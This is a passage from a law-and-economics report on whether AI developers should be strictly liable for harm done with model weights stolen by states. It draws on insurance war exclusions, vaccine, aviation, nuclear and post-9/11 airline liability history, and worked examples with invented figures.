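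Exclusive liability makes insurance easier to sell, because insurers can commit all their money to one party instead of holding some back for claims against suppliers and customers. For stolen weights, it would also shield the cloud provider whose computers held the copy from claims by anyone harmed, which would weaken the provider's incentive to protect the weights. The developer would have to restore that incentive through its contracts.

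### What insurers will not cover

Insurers have tried to limit their exposure to state attackers. *War exclusions in cyber policies*, an overview by the law firm DAC Beachcroft, describes the rules at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. In August 2022 Lloyd's told its underwriters that stand-alone cyber policies covering data breaches or property damage must exclude state-backed cyber attacks unless Lloyd's had granted an exemption. The rule applied to every such policy that began or was due for renewal from 31 March 2023.

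Some exclusions are broader than others. One of the original model clauses is titled "War, Cyber War and Limited Cyber Operation Exclusion". A later Lloyd's bulletin, *State backed cyber attack wordings*, sorts clauses into categories, and *Cyber war clauses* (2025), from the Lloyd's Market Association, lists wordings that the trade body has assessed as compliant. Whether a clause excludes the theft of model weights depends on its wording. A clause aimed at attacks that disrupt a whole country might leave a quiet theft covered, but if the state then used the model to shut down hospitals, that would be a separate state-backed attack.

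A hospital's own cyber policy may exclude the attack, so those who most need the developer's money may be uninsured too. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability for businesses could hurt the people it is meant to protect by making insurance against injury more expensive. This is a serious objection for customers, who pay part of that cost through prices. It applies less to strangers injured by a stolen model, who buy nothing from the developer and may have no insurance of their own against a state attack.

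Proving that a foreign state stole the weights helps the injured connect the developer's model to the attack. But if the developer's insurance policy excludes state-backed operations, the same proof lets the insurer refuse to pay.

Liability insurance for AI companies is also limited. TechRepublic's *Insurers Get Risk Averse With AI Coverage* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the US insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were asking regulators to let them limit their exposure to claims from AI agents and chatbots. A month earlier, Carrier Management (2025) described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had secured up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks, though one person said the figure was too high. An executive at Aon, OpenAI's insurance broker, said insurers lacked "enough capacity" for model providers.

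Even $300m is 0.3% of the harm in the invented example. In the AXRP interview, Weil put the largest existing policies of any kind at around $10bn. OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money in a "captive", an insurer it would own. That would reserve money for claims but wouldn't increase the total the group could pay.

The insurance shortage may persist even as insurers gain experience with AI claims. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists standard tests of insurability, including whether losses happen at random, whether insurers can assess them and whether the largest possible loss has a limit. Theft by a top-tier state does badly on all three, because the attacker chooses its target, experts disagree about its chance of success, and the harm depends on what the attacker does with the model. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that insurance can control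 risk only as far as tort law reaches, so it struggles with harms that nobody can trace to a cause.

### Shareholders or a ban

If no insurer will cover theft by a state, the effect of strict liability depends on whether the law requires insurance. If it doesn't, the developer's shareholders bear the charge, but only up to the value of the company. In the invented example, the charge is $2bn or $4bn a year, and the developer builds both models.

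If the law requires full cover and nobody sells it, the requirement amounts to a ban. It stops model A as well as model B, although A is worth $19.5bn more in its first year than it costs society. A requirement that the market could meet would have much less effect. If the developer with $40bn also had to buy $10bn of cover, it could pay $50bn after a theft. Even if every claim succeeded, its expected cost would be $5bn a year, including a fair premium, and it would still build B.

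Insurers often charge extra when they are unsure of a risk, but A would still be profitable at nearly three times the fair premium. The law would stop B without stopping A only if an insurer, or a government charging fees in advance, sold $100bn of cover for between $7.5bn and $29.5bn a year.

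## What liability did to vaccines, small aircraft, nuclear power and airlines

So far this report has supported the claim that liability reduces an activity only with Shavell's model and invented figures. The US Congress has acted on the same claim several times, limiting liability so that firms would keep producing. The industries it protected offer some of the best evidence on whether making firms pay for harm they could not avoid leads them to do less, although other things also changed in each industry at the time.

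### Childhood vaccines

Some children react badly to a vaccine however carefully it is made. American law did not originally hold manufacturers liable for this residual risk. According to the US National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985), manufacturers were strictly liable for defective vaccines, but a properly made vaccine with a proper warning was not defective, even if it was certain to hurt a few people.

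Some courts then stretched the duty to warn. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a girl in Texas developed polio after a county clinic gave her Wyeth's oral vaccine. Wyeth had printed the risk on the package insert, and experts testified that she had probably caught a natural strain. The court still held Wyeth liable because nobody had warned her parents. The National Research Council thought a sceptical lawyer could conclude that "manufacturers are going to pay, one way or the other".

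Two years later, that prospect held up the government's campaign to immunise the whole population against swine flu. Manufacturers couldn't buy insurance at a price they would accept and refused to carry the risk themselves. Congress made the federal government the defendant instead, with a right to recover its costs from negligent manufacturers. More than 45 million people had the injection, and by the end of 1983 the government had paid claimants over $73m, less than $2 per recipient. The risk turned out to be fairly cheap, but the manufacturers could not have known that, because there had been little time for safety testing.

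The largest withdrawal involved DTP, the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), DTP manufacturers faced nine lawsuits in total between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, and shortages followed when it had production problems in 1984.

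Manufacturers had actually paid much smaller sums. In spring 1984, four vaccine manufacturers told the National Research Council that they had 166 suits pending, but had paid only $2m in settlements over the previous decade and about $1.8m in legal costs. The manufacturers were responding mainly to what courts might do next. The Council observed that a manufacturer could eliminate the risk only if it stopped making the vaccine, which is how a firm responds in Shavell's model when more care doesn't help.

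Prices also rose sharply. Medtech Insight, a trade publication, puts the price of a DTP dose at 12 cents in 1980. When a congressman asked why Lederle charged $2.80 for a dose that cost it 20 cents, the company's president said liability accounted for perhaps 30–40% of sales, according to Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter. At that share, liability explains only about a dollar of the price. He also mentioned research and expansion, and companies can generally charge more after their rivals leave the market.

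Manning (1996), in *Is the Insurance Aspect of Producer Liability Valued by Consumers*, treated the higher price as payment for insurance that parents had to buy with the vaccine. If parents had valued the insurance at its cost, demand would not have fallen. But Manning estimated that by 1985 the change in liability had reduced the number of children properly immunised with the DTP and polio vaccines by about 1 million.

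Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Injured people must first claim from a federal fund, and they don't have to prove fault. If a listed injury appears within a set time after vaccination, the government must pay unless it shows that the vaccine was not the cause. Manufacturers are not liable for side effects that were unavoidable in a properly made vaccine with proper warnings. In *Bruesewitz*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act also bars claims that a different design would have been safer. By 2011, the fund had awarded more than $1.8bn in nearly 2,500 cases, according to Insurance Journal (2011).

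A tax on each dose pays for the fund. A note in the U.S. Code (2012) lists the original rates as $4.56 for DTP and 6 cents for the version without pertussis, the component blamed for most of the injuries. Congress thus replaced an unpredictable charge for injuries with a fixed charge on each dose, and set it higher for the vaccine whose injuries it expected to cost more. In 1997 it dropped most of that distinction and adopted a flat rate of 75 cents.

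Pink Sheet reports that Lederle's list price for DTP fell from $11.40 in 1986 to $5.41 a few years later. Buyers now also paid the tax, which brought the total to $9.97, about 13% below the 1986 price. Lederle attributed every reduction to fewer lawsuits and the federal programme.

Kim, Demir and colleagues (2023), in *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry*, tested whether output also rose by comparing four vaccines that the Act protected with others that it did not, using production data for 1980 to 1995. Output of the protected vaccines rose significantly, but output of certain other vaccines rose by three to six times as much when Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, began paying for them. Clinical trials responded to the Medicare payments but hardly at all to the protection from lawsuits.

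Liability therefore seems to have reduced vaccine production, but it was only one cause. Kim and colleagues also attribute the manufacturers' departures to rising production costs and a small market. Shortages continued after the Act, when lawsuits were no longer the main problem. A Duke University study, described in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Price to Avoid Vaccine Shortages, Say Researchers* (2016), found that each 10% increase in a vaccine's price was associated with a 1% lower probability of a shortage.

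Removing the charge does not seem to have made vaccines more dangerous. Philipson, Sun and Goldman, in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, found that the programme reduced prices without affecting safety. They argue that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already required more safety than the threat of lawsuits would have. If so, liability had raised the price of vaccines without making manufacturers more careful, as the tax account predicts.

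### Light aircraft

Makers of small private planes also said that liability was destroying their industry. Products liability law made them strictly liable for defects, and because a well-maintained plane can fly for decades, a manufacturer could face claims over one it had sold 30 years earlier. American manufacturers shipped 17,811 planes in 1978 and 928 in 1994, according to the General Aviation Manufacturers Association. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986, and Piper went bankrupt in 1991.

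The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most claims against manufacturers over planes and parts more than 18 years old. It applies to aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that were not flying scheduled services. It still allows claims against manufacturers that knowingly misled the aviation regulator, and claims by people who were not on board, such as a family whose house the plane hit.

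Cessna resumed production of piston-engined planes within a few years, and shipments reached 2,816 in 2000, about three times the 1994 level. The industry had asked for this law and credited it with the recovery. But shipments had already fallen to about 2,700 by 1983, after a recession, high interest rates and rising fuel prices, so liability can't account for most of the fall. Buyers could also choose from many used planes. The boom of the late 1990s helped the recovery, particularly in sales of business jets. Even in 2000, the industry shipped less than a sixth of its 1978 output.

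Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) avoided some of these difficulties by studying planes as they turned 18. It found that a plane became less likely to have an accident once its owner could no longer sue the manufacturer, and that owners and pilots behaved more cautiously. This fits Shavell's point about victims' own choices, since a pilot controls much of the risk.

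### Nuclear power

The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 has limited the liability of nuclear power operators almost since the industry began. When the economist Anthony Heyes described the scheme for the Cato Institute in 2002, each operator had to buy $200m of insurance per reactor. If an accident caused more damage than that, all the operators shared the excess, up to about $88m for each of the country's 103 reactors. This made about $9.5bn available in total, while estimates of the damage from a serious accident ran into the hundreds of billions.

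Congress meant the law to protect an infant industry for ten years. It has renewed the law repeatedly, most recently in 2024 for another 40 years. Trout's proposal for AI developers copies the law's main features.

A liability cap lowers the cost of running a reactor because the operator doesn't need insurance against losses above the cap. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated this saving from what insurers charged for the first $160m of cover and the nuclear regulator's estimate of the probability of a worst-case accident. They fitted a curve through these figures to estimate how likely accidents of every size were, then calculated what insurance above the cap would cost. They put the saving at $60m per reactor per year before 1982, when the cap was $560m, and $22m after Congress raised the cap to about $7bn in 1988.

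Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment on that article, argued that it had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. That would put the later figure between about $2m and $5.5m. But in his 2002 article for the Cato Institute, Heyes called both estimates unreliable, including his own, because the method assumes that insurers know the true risk and set their premiums accordingly. He thought nobody knew the true risk and that the real subsidy could be ten times larger than he had calculated. He put it somewhere between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, which means it could be minor or could exceed the price of the electricity.

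Geoffrey Rothwell later objected to the word "subsidy". Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on a pro-nuclear blog, quotes his conclusion that the Act had given the industry no direct subsidy. The post adds that without the Act, an operator would buy what insurance it could and then go bankrupt, so the injured would collect less. Whether the cap is a subsidy depends on the comparison. It is one compared with an operator that could pay for any accident, but it may not be compared with a real company that could go bankrupt, as Trout argues for AI developers.

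Whether the cap increased the number of reactors is unclear. Vice President Dick Cheney said that without it "nobody's going to invest in nuclear power plants". Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) criticises the cap for encouraging companies to build plants, including in risky places. But while the cap was in place, companies finished dozens of reactors already on order and ordered almost no new American ones for about three decades after the late 1970s. High construction costs and cheap gas are enough to explain the lack of orders. The cap may have kept the industry going but not been enough to attract new projects.

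The effect on care is also uncertain. Legal Planet argues that sharing the cost among all operators gives none of them a reason to consider the dangers of its own plant. Trout, however, reports that the industry's mutual insurer requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. The institute once got a company's two most senior executives dismissed by telling its board and the regulator about warnings they had ignored. Sharing the cost gives operators a reason to watch each other, but so may the industry's shared reputation and strict regulator.

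An economist quoted by Econlib (2016) defends the cap by arguing that full compensation would encourage too many people and businesses to settle near reactors, so an accident would do more damage. This argument does not apply to stolen AI models, because people cannot reduce their risk by living further away.

### Stolen nuclear material

Outside the United States, much of the nuclear industry operates under two treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963. Both make the operator of a nuclear installation liable without fault for damage from its nuclear material. The operator remains liable after someone has stolen the material, which is a close legal precedent for holding the victim of a theft liable for the damage that follows.

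Under the Vienna Convention, an injured person has to prove only that the damage came from an incident involving material from the operator's installation. The operator stays liable until another operator takes over the material, and a thief does not count as an operator. Someone contaminated by stolen plutonium can therefore claim compensation from the operator of the plant it came from, even if the plant was as secure as it could be.

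The treaties' time limits expressly cover theft. The Vienna Convention normally requires injured people to sue within ten years of the nuclear incident. If the material had been stolen, the ten years still run from the incident, but no one can sue more than 20 years after the theft. The original Paris Convention has the same limits. If a thief stole material in 1970 and released it in 1985, injured people could have sued the operator until 1990, five years after the release.

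Neither treaty makes the operator liable for an incident "directly due to an act of armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection". The original texts also excuse it for exceptional natural disasters, unless national law provides otherwise. The operator can recover what it pays from an individual who intended to cause the damage. Countries may also cap its liability. The Vienna Convention originally let them set the cap as low as $5m at the 1963 gold value of the dollar, but later amendments to both treaties raised the minimum to hundreds of millions.

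Terrorism is not one of the exceptions, so an operator generally pays if a terrorist group steals its material and uses it. Theft by a foreign intelligence service in peacetime does not obviously count as armed conflict. But the exception applies to the incident that causes the damage, so if the state later used the material in a war, the operator would probably owe nothing. A similar rule for AI would make a developer pay if a spy agency stole its model and criminals then used it to rob banks, but not if the agency's country used it to disable hospitals during an invasion.

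The United States joined neither treaty. Price–Anderson covers accidents that follow theft or sabotage, but excludes claims arising from an act of war.

These treaties are good evidence that governments have been willing to hold a careful owner liable for a thief's acts. They provide little evidence of whether that liability deters anything, since no large claim over stolen material seems to have tested the rule. Governments also wrote the treaties to help the nuclear industry grow. The treaties gave victims an insured defendant who was easy to identify, and limited how much operators could owe and for how long.

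### Airlines after 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, hijackers used four airliners as weapons, and most of the people they killed were on the ground. Claimants sued the airlines for negligence, arguing that better security would have kept the hijackers off the planes. In 2003 a federal judge in New York, Alvin Hellerstein, refused to dismiss those claims. He held that the airlines and their security contractors owed a duty to people on the ground, and that a hijacker crashing a plane was a foreseeable danger.

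The Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act, which became law eleven days after the September 11 attacks, limited the airlines' total liability for the attacks to the insurance they carried at the time. It also gave the industry $5bn in grants and up to $10bn in loan guarantees. In November 2001 Congress extended the limit to aircraft manufacturers, airport owners and others, but not to the companies that had screened the passengers.

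The injured and the families of the dead could claim from a federal fund if they gave up the right to sue most defendants. The fund paid about $7bn, and about 97% of the families of the dead chose it. Taxpayers therefore paid most of the compensation for deaths and injuries, without any court deciding whether the airlines had been careless.

Congress also let the Transportation Secretary certify that an airline was a victim of terrorism in any attack over the following 180 days, which would limit the airline's liability to people outside the plane to $100m. Within days of the September 11 attacks, insurers had given notice that they were withdrawing cover for such claims, and they offered only $50m in its place. Governments in several countries provided insurance themselves, and the American programme lasted until 2014.

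Governments acted so quickly that nobody saw whether uninsured liability would have grounded the airlines. Air travel fell, but passengers' fear explains much of the drop. Harumi Ito and Darin Lee (2005), in *Assessing the Impact of the September 11 Terrorist Attacks on U.S. Airline Demand*, estimated an immediate drop in demand of more than 30% and a lasting drop of about 7%.

The airline legislation matters more for what it might lead AI developers to expect. In the invented example, if a strictly liable developer thought there was an even chance that Congress would limit its payment to $10bn after a theft that caused $100bn of harm, its expected payment would fall from $10bn a year to $5.5bn. It would then gain $2bn from model B and build it. When a legislature rescues one industry from liability for an attack, it weakens the threat of liability in others, even if the law says a developer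 must pay in full.

### Hazardous work and small firms

Congress left liability in place in many other hazardous industries, and some of the work seems to have moved to small firms. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, studied American industries between 1967 and 1980, when courts became much more willing to award damages for diseases that appear years after exposure to a dangerous substance. The number of small firms grew faster in industries where these delayed hazards were greater. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the economy by about 20%.

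Their explanation is the judgment-proof problem across a whole economy, made worse because a small firm may have closed by the time its workers fall ill. Other causes are possible, such as lighter regulation of small firms or a general trend towards subcontracting, which may have been stronger in hazardous industries. The study compares industries, so it can't show that any particular firm moved work to avoid lawsuits.

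Training a frontier model costs too much for a company with few assets, so training is unlikely to move in the same way. A developer could more easily hire a contractor to store and run copies of the finished model. Most of the advantage of using a contractor would disappear if the developer stayed liable for every copy, as the nuclear treaties keep an operator liable for its material until another operator takes charge of it.

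### How closely these cases resemble weight theft

| Case | Does the risk remain after reasonable care? | Who is mainly injured? | Does an attacker cause the harm? | What does the risk grow with? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Yes | Recipients | No | Doses sold |
| Light aircraft | Partly | Pilots and passengers | No | Planes in service |
| Nuclear reactors | Yes | Strangers | Rarely | Reactors in operation |
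| Stolen nuclear material | Partly | Strangers | Yes | Material held or moved |
| Airlines in 2001 | Disputed | Strangers and passengers | Yes | Flights |
| Stolen model weights | Yes, if security can't stop the state | Strangers | Yes | Dangerous models kept, and their exposure |

Vaccines are the best evidence that producers withdraw when care can't prevent the harm, but vaccine makers could leave their market more easily than a company that depends on frontier AI. DTP was one product among many for large drug companies, and Lederle put its potential liability at 200 times its annual DTP sales. In the invented example, the harm from a theft is little more than three times what model A is worth in its first year. A company whose whole business is frontier AI would probably give up its weaker models and keep its best one. A large technology company with other sources of income might stop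 training frontier models.

Vaccine liability also raised the price of each dose for the families it was meant to protect. Manning found that customers did not value the insurance that liability gave them, but this is not an argument against compensating people injured by a stolen model, because most of them buy nothing from the developer.

A plane, like a stored model, can cause harm for years after it is finished. But a manufacturer cannot easily withdraw planes it sold decades ago, while a developer can delete a model it still holds. Liability should therefore change what a developer does with its old models more than it changed what Cessna could do about its old planes. The 1994 Act's exception for people on the ground also suggests that a legislature may be reluctant to take away strangers' claims, even when it is trying to rescue an industry.

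Nuclear power resembles AI more closely in the scale of the possible harm and the small number of companies that create it. Even with decades of operating history and insurance premiums to work from, economists' estimates of the value of the liability cap differed by more than a factor of ten. There would be even less data for estimating the expected harm from weight theft. The nuclear industry also had a regulator that could inspect every plant, so its safety record does not show what liability alone would achieve.

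In the 11 September attacks, as in a theft of weights, foreign attackers got past a company's security and used its property against people who had no dealings with the company. But airport security in 2001 was weak, and locked cockpit doors were an inexpensive improvement. The lawsuits concerned precautions that the airlines might reasonably have taken, so they are a better precedent for suing a developer that had not yet reached SL3 than for holding one liable after it had taken every worthwhile precaution.

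The nuclear treaties do hold even a careful operator liable, but they cover a material that is much easier to guard and count than model weights. Physical protection can make plutonium very difficult to steal, so liability gives the operator a reason to take precautions that work. If a thief gets some anyway, an inspector can find that the stock is short. Copying a model leaves nothing missing, so if the time limit for claims ran from the date of the theft, as the treaties' 20-year limit does, the thief might be the only one who knew when it began.

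## Lost benefits, rival developers and the attacker's gain

In the invented example, strict liability rightly stops model B, which is worth $8bn to its developer in its first year but costs $10.5bn in security and expected harm. This comparison leaves out B's value to anyone else. It also assumes that the attacker could not have done the same harm without the theft, and that nobody else builds B once its developer gives it up. If B benefits others or either assumption is false, the charge may be too high.

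### Benefits the developer does not collect

An external benefit is a gain from an activity that goes to people who do not pay for it. If a researcher uses B to find a flaw in free software, everyone who runs that software becomes safer, but B's developer collects only the researcher's subscription. Suppose B gives other people $5bn of such benefits in its first year. Society then gains $2.5bn from B, because total benefits are $13bn and total costs are $10.5bn. The developer receives none of the $5bn, so under strict liability it still expects to lose $2.5bn and does not build B.

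Customers' gains above the price they pay matter in the same way. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) gives the example of a railway that opens a line to a town. The townspeople may gain more than the railway earns, because it can't charge each of them the most they would pay. An AI developer ignores its customers' extra gains just as it ignores a stranger's. B could therefore be worth much more than $8bn even if, as Weil argues, AI developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of better models while third parties bear most of the risk.

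Strict liability makes developers pay all the costs of an activity when they collect only some of its benefits. Ramakrishnan considers this a powerful objection to strict liability, and an especially strong one for AI models, which people can use for almost anything. The traditional answer, which an English judge gave in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), is that the public is better off without a dangerous machine that does not earn enough to pay for its damage. Ramakrishnan rejects this answer, saying that real markets also lose useful products, such as vaccines.

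In *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability*, Hylton (2008) bases the choice between strict liability and negligence on how far people impose similar risks on each other and how far an activity's benefits, as well as its risks, go to outsiders. For stolen weights, the first factor favours strict liability, since hospital patients pose no comparable danger to an AI developer. The second may favour negligence, so the theory gives no clear answer for B until someone estimates the outside benefits. According to *The Domain of Torts*, a law review article, courts already apply different rules depending on whether the injurer was seeking a private or a public benefit. A company selling subscriptions would probably count as seeking a private benefit, even if the public also gained.

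With $5bn of outside benefits, B's developer should pay $5bn a year, the expected harm from a state theft minus those benefits. Strict liability charges $10bn and negligence charges nothing, so each is wrong by $5bn. If every model carried B's risk and B's outside benefits, society would want those worth at least $5.5bn a year to their developers. Negligence would also allow models worth between $0.5bn and $5.5bn, and strict liability would stop models worth between $5.5bn and $10.5bn. The better rule depends on how many models fall in each range and how much society loses from each one wrongly allowed or stopped. Shavell accepts in a footnote that larger outside benefits strengthen the case for negligence, and larger harms the case for strict liability.

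A negligence rule can also discourage a useful activity. Gilo's *Negligence and insufficient activity* gives the example of a factory that earns $1,000 and does $110 of harm. If it expanded, it would earn $1,100 and do $130 of harm. A taller smokestack costing $120 would prevent all the harm, but a court would require it only at the larger size, where the harm exceeds that cost. The owner therefore stays small and keeps $1,000 instead of $980, although expanding and building the smokestack would leave society $90 better off.

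A developer could avoid a duty to buy security in the same way, by training a weaker model. In the earlier variation, a complete $7bn programme lowers the state's chance of theft to 2%, so due care requires it for model A. Suppose a weaker version of A is worth $27bn instead of $30bn, and its theft would cause $85bn of harm. The programme would then prevent only $6.8bn of expected harm, less than its cost, so a court would not require it. Under negligence, the developer trains the weaker version and gains $26.5bn instead of $22.5bn, while society loses $2.5bn. A developer can avoid the duty this way only if an effective defence exists.

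### Paying for benefits separately

Shavell and Weil would keep strict liability and use subsidies to reward benefits to outsiders. In Shavell's example, a blasting job does $5,000 of harm to outsiders and brings them $1,000 of benefits, so its price should rise by $4,000. Strict liability adds $5,000 and negligence adds nothing, but strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy adds the right amount. Negligence alone would produce the right price only if the benefits equaled the harm.

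| Outside benefits of model B (invented figures) | Society's gain if B exists | Negligence | Strict liability | Strict liability with an equal subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$2.5bn | Developer builds B | Does not build | Does not build |
| $1bn | −$1.5bn | Developer builds B | Does not build | Does not build |
| $5bn | $2.5bn | Developer builds B | Does not build | Developer builds B |

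In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that letting developers impose risks on others is a "poorly targeted implicit subsidy". The invented figures support his argument, because negligence saves B's developer $10bn a year whether B gives other people $5bn or nothing, and would save it more if B were more dangerous. Weil would instead direct grants, tax credits and prizes to the kinds of AI development that benefit outsiders, and he notes that Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies.

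Weil accepts that excusing developers could make sense if liability reduced outside benefits by more than it reduced outside risk, and if there were no more precise way to reward the benefits. The first condition is too strict. Stopping B removes $10bn of outside risk and only $5bn of outside benefits, so Weil's test favours liability. But stopping B also destroys the $7.5bn that the developer would have gained after paying for security, leaving society $2.5bn worse off.

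Ramakrishnan doubts that governments could set such subsidies accurately. He isn't sure they could do it even for cars, and AI models have a much wider and less predictable range of uses. He also argues that a general subsidy would not correct particular decisions, such as whether a model should write code that a few users might misuse. Only a subsidy tied to a specific capability in specific circumstances would correct those decisions. He thinks that such a subsidy would take great expertise to run and that legislators are unlikely to enact one. Until they do, he says, courts should not impose strict liability on activities with large outside benefits.

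The argument about particular decisions is weaker for stolen weights, because liability for theft gives a developer no reason to refuse its customers' requests. One payment per model could therefore be enough to get B built. But the argument still applies when a developer considers leaving dangerous abilities out of the weights. In the earlier example, leaving them out would save model A's developer $6bn a year in expected damages. If the abilities were worth $4bn a year to the developer and $3bn to other people, the developer would remove them and society would lose a net $1bn a year. A general payment for building A would not change that decision, so the government would have to pay specifically for those abilities.

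### Harm the attacker could have done anyway

The charge should also reflect only the harm that the theft adds. A state that steals a model may already be developing a similar one, or may soon be able to download one. Suppose the stolen copy would do $40bn of harm a year for two and a half years, for the total of $100bn in the example. If the attacker would have had an equally capable model after one year anyway, the theft adds only the first year's $40bn.

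| When the attacker would have had an equal model (invented figures) | Harm added by the theft | Right charge per year | Society's gain from B, without outside benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | $40bn | $4bn | $3.5bn |
| After 18 months | $60bn | $6bn | $1.5bn |
| After two years | $80bn | $8bn | −$0.5bn |
| Not within two and a half years | $100bn | $10bn | −$2.5bn |

B is worth building if the attacker would catch up in less than about 22 months. Two forecasts from 2026 are shorter than that. Ramakrishnan cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said in April that Chinese open models would match the company's newest model at hacking within a year and a half. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, expected China to have a model like Mythos by early 2027. Both are predictions about a few abilities rather than measurements of how far open models lag. Clark's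 covers only hacking, and the gap may be longer for other dangerous abilities.

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, could shorten the gap. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported in September that the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI had said China-based AI companies were using distillation against US frontier models. The warning is good evidence that companies are trying distillation, but it doesn't show how closely their models match the originals.

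In principle, the ordinary rules of causation would make the developer pay only for the harm the theft added. A victim must usually show that the injury would not have happened without the stolen copy, so a hospital attacked in the first year would recover damages, and one attacked after the state had its own equal model would not. But a court is unlikely to know when the state would have caught up, and it decides each claim on whether the injury would more likely than not have been avoided without the theft. Suppose the attacks did $100bn of harm and there was a 60% chance, for every victim, that the attacker would have done the same harm without the theft. No victim could win and the developer would pay nothing, though the theft added $40bn of expected harm. If the chance was 40%, every victim would win and the developer would pay the full $100bn, though the theft added only $60bn.

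Courts relax the rules of proof mainly when the evidence of carelessness is strong, so they are unlikely to do so for people injured after a theft from a careful developer. Ramakrishnan speculates that under strict liability judges might even examine causation more rigorously and dismiss more claims.

Subtracting the harm that the attacker could have done anyway could also reward a developer for letting attackers distil its models. Suppose the attacker could do $60bn of the $100bn of harm with an imitation made by distilling B. If courts subtracted that $60bn, B's developer would expect to pay $4bn a year for theft, but $10bn if it prevented distillation. It could therefore expect to save $6bn a year by leaving suspicious customers alone. Courts could remove this incentive by refusing to subtract harm that the attacker could have done by copying the same developer's models in another way.

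Shavell criticizes the rule that exempts common activities from strict liability. He argues that whether someone should pay for harm from a dangerous activity doesn't depend on how many other people do it. His proof assumes that the harm depends only on that person, the potential victims and the liability rule. That assumption fails for stolen weights, because every comparable model the attacker can already use reduces the harm a theft adds. The charge should therefore fall as dangerous models spread, but their spread is no reason to drop it while a theft still adds harm.

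### Rivals who pay nothing

If strict liability stops a US developer from building B, a foreign company might build a similar model for the same customers and pay nothing if a state steals it. Such replacement is harder for taxi services, because a firm in another city can't take over the trips that a strictly liable driver gives up.

This would make the public less safe if the foreign company had poor security. In the invented example, an unprotected model has a 30% yearly chance of theft, by criminals or a state, so its expected harm is $30bn, compared with $10bn for the well-protected B. Stopping B at home would therefore reduce expected harm only if the chance of an unprotected foreign model replacing it was below one in three. If the foreign company was in the attacker's own country, the state might not need to steal the model. Assuming it simply took the weights, the chance of replacement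 would have to be below 10%.

These thresholds apply only to models that a rival builds because the US developer gave up. A state-backed laboratory racing to match US models would probably build its own version of B whether or not the US developer gave up, so US liability would not be the cause. Commercial rivals are more likely to respond to a gap in the market.

Weil thinks the fear that liability will chill innovation is overstated, because there will still be strong reasons to invest in AI if it is as promising as people expect. He compares liability with making companies pay for pollution even when they produce useful goods such as steel. His argument holds for model A, which still earns its developer $19.5bn in the first year under strict liability. It applies less to B and other weaker models, the ones that might move abroad.

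Weil acknowledges that tort liability alone doesn't stop companies from moving to places with weaker rules. He suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's tort judgments, but thinks it may not be feasible. A country with a large market could act alone by requiring any company that sells AI services there to accept liability for its weights, wherever it stores them. This would cover companies that want those customers, but not foreign state laboratories or developers that give their models away. Weil also notes that private lawsuits become less effective if a government nationalises AI development.

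### What the thief gains

Strict liability makes the developer pay damages but does not raise the thief's costs. It may even make theft more attractive to a state, which would get a copy of the model and also leave a rival state's leading AI company owing up to $100bn. The damages would mostly move money from the company's shareholders to the injured, so a country that was home to both would not lose a further $100bn. But it could lose the company, or the research the company could no longer afford.

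A state would probably be motivated enough to steal the weights without this extra reward. It might also prefer to keep the theft secret, and the developer owes damages only if victims can prove the theft. But if the prospect of hurting a rival's company made the state try harder and raised its yearly chance of success only slightly, from 10% to 11%, each exposed model would carry another $1bn of expected harm a year.

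Strict liability can also reduce what the thief gets, because a state can't steal a model that the developer never trained or has already deleted. Weil doubts that developers could stop state hackers even if they were liable, and suggests that frontier models may need prescriptive rules and direct government help with cybersecurity.

Some of the attacker's gain is harm that no court would make the developer pay for. Weil gives a hypothetical example in which Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese laboratories approach the frontier, and OpenAI then rushes out an unsafe system to stay ahead. Weil thinks no court could plausibly hold Meta liable for the harm that system did, because the connection is too indirect. A theft could put the same pressure on other developers, so the charge may be too low as well as too high. If a theft of B did another $30bn of harm in this way, expected harm would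 rise by $3bn a year. B would then cost society $0.5bn more than it was worth, even counting its $5bn of outside benefits.

### Why slower development may be the right result

Some supporters of liability consider slower development a good result. Shavell writes that when strict liability leads people to do less of something, this is evidence that they were doing too much of it. That holds only if the liability equals the harm minus any benefits to others. Weil makes the more limited claim that developers who must pay for harm may slow down to make their systems safe, and that this is "often a desirable outcome".

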